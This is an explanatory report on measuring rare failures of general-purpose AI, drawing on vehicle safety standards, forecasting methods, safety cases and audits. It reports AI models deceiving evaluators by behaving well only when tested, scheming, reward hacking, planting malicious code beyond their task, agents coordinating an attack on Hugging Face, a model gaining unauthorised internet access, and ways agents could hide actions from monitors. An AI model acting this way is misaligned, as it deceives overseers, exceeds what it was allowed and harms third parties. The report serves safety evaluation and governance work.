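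Road hazards mostly arise by chance, but some AI users deliberately look for failures. Someone who wants a harmful answer can reword the request or ask again. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. Rewording can be far more effective than repeating. Angell and colleagues had an AI model paraphrase 309 harmful requests without trying to get round any safeguards. For one request, paraphrasing raised the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A failure rate averaged over ordinary prompts is therefore a poor guide to what a determined user can get.

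A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share r of the test prompts and always behaves well on those. Only the others provide evidence, so the upper limit after n clean prompts is

3 / [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises 99% of a million prompts as tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000 instead of 3 in a million. If it recognises all of them, the results are no evidence of how it behaves in real use. Wu and Hilton discuss an extreme version called deceptive alignment, in which a model looks for signs that it is in training and behaves well only then. More testing of the same kind would lower the calculated limit for such a model without reducing its failure rate in real use.

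### Failures that a small test can measure

Some serious failures are common enough to count in tests. In September 2026, AISI reported tests of a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. The model planted malicious code in software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of simulated runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and zero for GPT-5.5.

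A hundred runs would measure a rate of 29.2% to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 6.3%. They could not establish that GPT-5.5 never does this, because seeing no cases in 100 runs is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. For GPT-6 Astra, the sample size is a minor problem compared with uncertainty about what the rate means outside the test. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have been aware of the simulation. The model also ran without its usual safeguards, in situations AISI chose, so the 29.2% is not an estimate of how often it would attack anyone in ordinary use.

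Test results depend heavily on the choice of situations. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. In AISI's runs, Astra carried out attacks more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because the two tests measured different behaviour in different situations. A developer can make either model look safer by reporting only one of them.

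### Runs that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that one run's failure has no effect on another's. An incident in July 2026 shows that this assumption can be badly wrong for agents. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

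An evaluator could count this as one failure in one experiment, as 700 failures among the 1,200 agents that communicated (58%), or as 700 among all those launched (less than 4%). Because the agents influenced one another, the incident is closer to a single observation than to 700, so the evaluator could not use any of these figures to predict the outcome of the next experiment. METR also found that the agents together reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing each agent separately, however many times, would have missed part of the danger.

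The earlier formula for faults shared across a fleet, 3k/n, also applies to such groups of failures. A million runs without a failure limit the rate to 3 per million if failures occur singly, but only to 2,100 per million if they occur 700 at a time. Even the higher limit assumes that the groups are independent of one another.

### Forecasting a failure before it happens

Researchers have looked for ways to estimate the rate of failures that are too rare to count. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, starts from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt produces a particular behaviour, such as an answer with instructions for making a dangerous substance. An ordinary test only records whether an answer was harmful, so it can't distinguish a prompt that produces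 a harmful answer once in a million times from one that does so once in a trillion.

For one specific sentence, the tester doesn't have to wait for a failure. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and multiplying these along the sentence gives the probability of the whole. The tester can then rank the prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that, for the most dangerous prompts,

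−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

They fit A and k to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test and extend the curve to larger n. They justify this with extreme value theory, which traffic researchers use to extrapolate from near misses to crashes.

In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 prompts. One in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. The formula gives the rest of the table.

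| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the curve is right, the model gives about one harmful answer per million prompts. Testing one answer to each of the same 1,000 prompts and finding none harmful would only put an upper limit of 3,000 per million on the estimated rate. The forecast is much more precise because it uses how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful answer and assumes a shape for the rest of the curve.

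### How accurate are the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 chemical and biological substances. For each substance, an AI model wrote 100,000 prompts that asked for instructions. The researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and compared the forecasts with the actual values.

The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and those from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within that range 86% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the prompts. But the average error was a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same full set of forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a typical factor of at least 3,000, so a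 developer who relies on a single forecast could be very wrong.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer during a deployment. Forecasts from 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average, compared with roughly 300 for the simpler method. In most of these experiments, though, an answer counted as a failure only if it was one exact sentence, and a model can express the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer containing a key term as a failure, which required sampling up to 500 answers per prompt. Its forecasts of the highest risk were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

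Other tests concerned misaligned actions, such as choosing to gain power or avoid being switched off. Forecasts of these actions were also fairly accurate, but the tests used artificial multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right option may act differently in an open-ended task.

The largest deployment in the study was at most 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas going from 1,000 prompts to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at such scales because the graph is logarithmic and has to be extended only a little further, but nobody has checked this against real outcomes. They also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, though they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt.

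An elicitation probability is better evidence than a near miss on the road, because it is the probability of the failure itself. But extrapolation can't reveal a separate kind of failure that didn't show up in the test at all. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is in an unusual format that always produces a harmful answer. A sample of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing none of these. The ten most dangerous prompts in the sample would then show no sign of the problem, much as records of a car's late braking wouldn't show that it can't detect a certain kind of wheelchair.

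### Using the inside of the model

Wu and Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, had set out the general problem in October 2024 under the name low-probability estimation. The tester specifies a model M, a distribution of inputs D and a property C that an output either has or lacks. The task is to estimate

P[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D

when the probability is too small to measure by random sampling. In their experiments, the property was that the model's next word would be one particular word. They chose words with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they knew from their 4.3 billion trials. Each method then had to estimate these using only 65,536 runs of the model.

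Two methods used importance sampling, as in the simulated driving tests. They gave the best results, but they work only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried a method that doesn't need such inputs. It records the model's internal state just before the output for many inputs, splits each state into two parts, and pairs every first part with every second part. With 65,536 recordings, this gives 4.3 billion artificial states, and the method calculates what share of them would produce the word.

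That calculation treats the two parts as independent, an assumption that failed for redundant software and perception channels. Wu and Hilton choose the parts to be uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent in rare cases. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. They still see promise in the approach because some failures are practically impossible to find by searching. They give the example of a program that scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output, though anyone can estimate that output's probability by treating the result as random.

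If such estimates became reliable, they could help with models that recognise tests. A tester would define a distribution that gives every situation the model might meet in use at least a tiny probability, then estimate whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This is still a long way off. Wu and Hilton's models had at most four layers and their inputs were independently chosen words, whereas the behaviour people worry about takes many steps.

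In 2026, Angell and colleagues extended this work by measuring the risk of complete answers. They sampled from a deliberately less safe version of each model and corrected the result. They matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. Some of their estimates are as low as one in 200 billion, which is too low to check against the 10,000 ordinary answers they used for comparison. The method needs access to the model's weights and has so far covered only single questions and answers. It could also miss kinds of harmful answers that the less safe version rarely gives.

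*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) looks for the kinds of question on which a model tends to fail, and reports relative errors of about 1% for failure rates between 0.01% and 0.1%. At a failure rate of 0.01%, plain sampling would need about 100 million questions to be as precise.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the model's answers, so outsiders can use it on commercial systems. It estimates the probability of a rare failure in steps. At each step, the test keeps the worst answers and generates new ones around them. If it keeps the worst tenth twice, and 30% of the last new answers count as failures, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. With as few as 200 answers, the researchers estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive text. Their prompts came from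 an artificial distribution, however, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI researchers have tried to measure how often failures occur with the prompts people actually send. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took conversations with earlier models, cut each off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next answer. Because the conversations are a random sample of real use, each situation appears about as often as it did for the earlier models. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations. After release, the researchers compared their forecasts with the misbehaviour they found in use.

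The forecasts were mostly within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that rates would not change from the previous model. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", a way of exploiting flaws in how a model's work is scored. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce.

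The model also showed about as much awareness of being tested as it did in real use, and much less than in traditional tests. This is encouraging, but the measurement may miss awareness that the model doesn't express. Sample size also still limits the method. The researchers expected to detect a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred in at least about 0.003% of conversations, or 30,000 in a billion. They left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover some of the uses where a failure could do the most harm.

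### Is the limit looser than for vehicles?

One position is that the limit is at least as strict for general-purpose AI as for vehicles. Dorman and Gillman (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use because models have so many users. At a billion prompts a day, or 365 billion a year, a test would need about 1.1 trillion prompts without a failure to show that a failure is expected at most once a year. The test would also have to represent future use, including prompts from people looking for failures.

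Angell and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that estimating rare failures is feasible. A developer has advantages over a road tester, who has to wait for a crash. The developer can run millions of tests in parallel, read probabilities directly from the model and steer it towards failure.

The evidence supports the second position when testers can define a failure, recognise it in a single answer and roughly predict what users will ask. For such failures, the new methods have reduced the number of samples needed by factors of ten to several thousand, with the largest gains on the smallest models. The first position is stronger for long agent tasks, determined adversaries, interacting agents and models that recognise tests, mainly because the tested runs may not resemble real ones, and a larger sample doesn't fix that. Dorman and Gillman describe the study of rare events in language models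 as still in its infancy, so the present results give little reason to assume that the same methods will work on these harder cases.

### When the first failure is too many

Waymo will eventually be able to measure its fatality rate because it can keep counting miles and correcting its software after a fatal crash. A developer can learn the rate of wrong answers or minor data leaks in the same way. Counting failures doesn't work for a harm that nobody can reverse or contain, such as a pandemic started with a model's help. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, and here even one would be unacceptable. Wu and Hilton give this as a reason for estimating the probability of behaviour that has never occurred.

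Testing alone can't fill the gap. Suppose society will accept at most a 1% chance of one such failure in N uses of a model. The failure rate must then be below 0.01/N, and by the rule of three the clean test must contain

3 / (0.01 / N) = 300N

uses. The test would have to be 300 times as long as the deployment it was meant to justify. For a billion conversations, that is 300 billion, all of them representative and correctly graded.

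Releasing the model gradually also helps less than it does for cars. A small first stage limits the damage from an ordinary mishap but may not do so for an irreversible one. Littlewood and Strigini showed that, without other evidence, a first stage without failures gives only an even chance that a second stage of the same length will have none.

Developers can still watch for warning signs. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, so that developers can act before it reaches a dangerous level. This could work for a failure that gradually becomes more likely and that someone has already thought to measure. AISI found earlier incidents valuable for deciding what to test, but it calls detecting failures that no earlier model has shown "an urgent and open technical question".

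## What can developers of general-purpose AI take from these standards?

Makers of vehicles and aircraft can't count their rarest failures before release either, so they also restrict where a system operates, set criteria before testing, release in stages and let outsiders check their reasoning. AI developers have begun to copy these practices. But each works only under certain conditions, and a model that answers whatever people type meets only some of those conditions.

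### Limiting what the system can reach

An operating domain defined by subject is hard to enforce. Waymo can enforce its cars' domain because software can check which road they are on. A chatbot's developer can forbid requests for help with weapons, but the software can check only the user's words, and the user can pass off the request as homework.

Limiting what a system can reach is easier than proving that it rarely fails. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training the company's most capable models with no live internet access, behind several layers of isolation. Like a switch that keeps a drone from crossing a boundary, this isolation doesn't depend on the model behaving well.

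But the barrier can fail. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI paused training and had teams of AI agents try to break out. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October.

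An evaluator needs evidence about the barrier that contains a model as well as about the model. If the strongest current agents make 1,000 independent attempts to escape and all fail, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that their chance of success is at most 0.3% per attempt. That bound would not apply to a more capable model, so the developer would have to repeat the test with each new one.

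### Setting criteria before the test

The evaluator of a road test decides in advance how many deaths to allow. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes a similar practice for AI. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain safeguards in place, and must delay release or development if they are missing. In the main example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must ensure that consumers can't easily get that help from it.

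Such a commitment establishes when safeguards are necessary, but "no easy way" does not specify a failure rate. Engineers can set a limit on needless braking because they know roughly how often it ends in an injury. AI developers have no comparable data on how often a harmful answer leads to an attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, mainly examined Anthropic's first framework and found no rigorous justification for its numerical thresholds. Even a rough limit has some value, since the aviation limit of one in a billion also began as a rough estimate. Publishing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to lower its standard after seeing the results.

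A developer can also require a new model to be no worse than the last one. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest about its own actions than GPT-6 Astra and more likely to go beyond its task without asking. These failures are common enough to compare in tests, but the requirement does not protect against a rare failure that both models share.

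OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposed safety standards that all leading developers would share. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

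Under its proposed limits for superintelligence, OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal doesn't specify who would enforce the limits.

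### Searching for triggering conditions

A carmaker looking for triggering conditions can start from the known effects of low sun, rain and fog on a camera. Nobody has an equally good theory of what makes a language model misbehave, so developers learn much about the causes from incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed failures that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access and built new tests from the incidents. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also recommends that tests match real tasks in kind and length.

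The length of a test conversation matters because some failures develop over several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 Anthropic paper arguing that single-prompt tests may not show how models behave in real situations. A model might refuse a request at first but comply after the user has gradually changed the context. If each user message can be one of ten kinds, a conversation with six user messages can take a million forms.

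In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply safety engineering methods to this problem. They suggest a hazard log, which lists known hazards and tracks what the developer has done about each. They also want the search for hazards to start before training. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers make throughout its development, and that successful test flights are only part of the evidence for its safety.

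A developer could start by removing dangerous knowledge about weapons from the training data. Removing all of it is impractical, so the developer would also train the model to refuse, add further safeguards for requests that still get through, and record who accepts the remaining risk. That person might also have to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more. This approach carries over well from vehicles to general-purpose AI for hazards that somebody has identified, but it doesn't uncover unknown hazards in either field.

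### Stages, alarms and updates

OpenAI now moves a model through three stages: research in isolated environments, use by its own employees, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The July incidents show the benefit of this approach, because employees encountered the new failures before the public did.

Early stages cover far fewer tasks than later ones, which limits what they can show. Suppose 1,000 employees each give a model ten tasks a day for 30 days without a serious failure. At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below one in 100,000 tasks. If the public gives the model ten million tasks a day after release, there could still be almost 100 serious failures a day. The first stage also contains the damage only if the isolation holds. For example, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in a test environment.

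Alarms with fixed thresholds have also carried over, though they have to work much faster. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, using monitoring that adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. If the concern involves a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. The shuttle company could wait a month for nine late detections of wheelchair users because a late detection didn't have to end in a collision.

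The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and to set blocking thresholds. This indicator comes closer to those in UL 4600, which are signs that a claim in the safety case may be false. It would help developers check the claim that test results predict behaviour in use, as long as models show some sign when they recognise a test.

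Developers can rerun the same tests on an updated model within days, so reassessment is easier for a model than for a car. Deciding when to reassess is harder, because even an unchanged model becomes more dangerous if someone connects it to a bank account or a laboratory robot. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must also revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk.

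### Safety cases for AI models

Researchers began to adapt the safety case to advanced AI in 2024. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, described four arguments that a developer could make:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried |
| Control | Safeguards would stop it |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause a catastrophe but would not |
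| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

Arguing that a model is unable to cause harm largely avoids the problem of counting rare failures. A model that can break into a network usually succeeds more than once in a million attempts, so a modest number of tests can reveal the skill, provided that the testers get the model to do its best. An argument that a capable model is trustworthy has to cover the rare occasions when it misbehaves. As models improve, developers are becoming less able to use the first argument, which is easier to support. In August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, so it could no longer base a safety case about cyberattacks on the model's inability to carry them out.

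*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. The objective must be an outcome, such as the model being safe enough, and testing the model with the best available methods doesn't establish that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took up the idea the same year. Its paper *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers, but leaves questions of method open. AISI also worked with Apollo Research on *Towards Safety Cases For AI Scheming* (2024), which is about models that covertly pursue their own goals and hide their abilities and aims.

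OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to make such cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

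*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes the procedure. The training team writes the case, then a colleague from outside the team looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report. The team has to respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can each veto the run. If a new problem undermines the case, the company must be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

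The dissenting report is a sensible guard against confirmation bias, although its author works for the same company. Clymer and colleagues had briefly made a similar suggestion, that reviewers consider a "risk case" alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that British defence authorities examined risk cases and rejected them.

OpenAI's guidelines cover training with reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Neither 卜 nor The Indian Express reports that they set a maximum failure rate. In November OpenAI wrote that it had introduced safety cases. Mowshowitz doubts the plan would be enough but thinks fully carrying it out would be a large improvement.

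### An example, from top claim to evidence

Feakins and colleagues sketch a safety case whose top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They support this claim by considering two hazardous events. In one, the model helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the other, the model is deceptively aligned, so it behaves well only while it is in training or under test. For each event, they describe controls during development, at deployment and after release, and cite published research as evidence.

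The part about weapons has the firmer evidence. Removing dangerous material from the training data doesn't depend on the model behaving as intended, and testers can count how often the model still gives harmful instructions.

The argument is weakest on deceptive alignment. Part of the evidence comes from tests by OpenAI and Apollo Research, in which a training method called deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If the rate in real use were 1%, the model would scheme in 10,000 of every million agent runs. A monitor that caught 99% of these would miss 100. Supporting the top claim would then require evidence about how many of those 100 could end in catastrophe.

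The 1% may also be wrong for real use, because a deceptively aligned model would hide its scheming in tests. It might evade the monitor in the same runs, so multiplying the two rates would repeat the mistake of treating redundant channels as independent. The example covers only two hazards, while the top claim covers every route to catastrophe, including cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues present it as an illustration, not a finished case.

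They find a similar gap in a template from AISI researchers for arguing that a model can't assist cyberattacks. One claim in it, that the system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. If the evidence is that the model failed a set of hacking tasks, the developer still has to explain why those tasks were hard enough and why real attackers could not get better results from the model.

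*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* applies the Assurance 2.0 method to a claim that a model cannot help with cyber misuse. It found that confidence in the safety case was hard to quantify, but that trying to do so led to improvements in the case. It also tested a version of the Delphi process, in which experts normally give separate estimates, read each other's reasons and revise, with language models playing all the experts. Using models makes the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is limited evidence.

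Engineers usually weigh a risk by combining its probability with its severity. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of human extinction seems infinite, so even a negligible probability of it would rule out release. They suggest using the British rule that a risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. But to apply the rule, the company needs to estimate how much risk each precaution removes.

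### What could an outsider check?

Illinois has the strictest audit law in the United States, signed by the governor on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the law, as summarised in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models before deploying them, and disclose critical safety incidents. They must also hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the starting date as 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

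The auditor checks compliance with the law's framework requirements and, according to DLA Piper (2026), must have access to all necessary materials. Cooley (2026) sees the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document their processes to making them show that they work as intended.

Auditing whether a company followed its own safety framework is useful, but it may not test a claim that failures are rare. Suppose the framework promises to try 10,000 harmful requests on each new model and to hold the model back if it answers more than five. An auditor can confirm that the company ran the test and abided by the result, but might not check whether those requests resemble the ones attackers will send. The outside audit of Waymo's safety case programme had a similar limitation.

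| Arrangement | What outsiders can examine | Could they check a claimed failure rate? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The materials an auditor needs to check compliance | Only if the framework contains such a claim and the auditor tests it |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Reports to regulators, and the model itself if the European Commission requests access | Yes, if the failure is common enough to test |
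| Companies' published reports | Results that the company chooses to present | Rarely, without the test data |
| Evaluators working inside a company | Internal systems and records, on agreed terms | Yes, and most directly |

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models itself, so it depends less on developers than a reader of company reports does. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its EU and Californian duties, mainly covers models it has released. It also covers some internal use, when a model might get around human oversight.

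Evaluators inside a company can examine systems that no public report describes. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, carried out a pilot review at OpenAI in 2026. The Straits Times reports that they found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Evaluators with such access could also measure how often a monitor misses incidents. If they planted 300 varied, realistic incidents in the records and the monitor flagged them all, they could say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of incidents of those kinds.

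Incident reports are harder to interpret. Road crashes usually leave wreckage, injured people and a police record, but an AI agent can enter a computer system without anyone noticing, so the count depends on how carefully the developer searches. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its models' activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Outsiders can't calculate a failure rate from that without knowing how many runs the review covered. Researchers had the same problem with Cruise, which reported crashes but not mileage. Requiring developers to publish the number of agent runs, by type of task, alongside their incidents would help outsiders more than another general description of the safety process.

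It would also help if developers agreed on what counts as a run and what counts as a failure. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz, and could use it to settle these definitions.

### Copying the form without the substance

Vehicle standards are a weaker model for general-purpose AI than they appear, because they grew out of a long record of accidents. Kalra and Paddock took their human benchmark from official records of road deaths, and engineers know many of the ways a car can hurt someone. An AI developer could copy the headings of a vehicle safety case without having comparable data or a comparable list of hazards.

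Feakins and colleagues call such a document "paper safety" because it confirms a decision the company has already made. They also note that Clymer, Buhl and their colleagues justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power. That justification no longer applies if AI developers adopt the name but none of the methods. Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom they cite, thinks that safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

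They reply to Greenblatt that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. Writing the argument down also makes it easier to see what is missing. In their example, a reader can follow the reasoning from the top claim to a rate of scheming in tests, and see that nothing connects that rate to the probability of a catastrophe. Readers could miss that gap in a long report that listed the same test results without an argument.

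This is a good reason to write safety cases even when the evidence is poor, as long as a gap in the evidence can change the decision. For the most serious failures, a developer writing an honest case would have to leave the failure rate blank. Under OpenAI's guidelines, its own senior staff would then decide whether the training run should go ahead.
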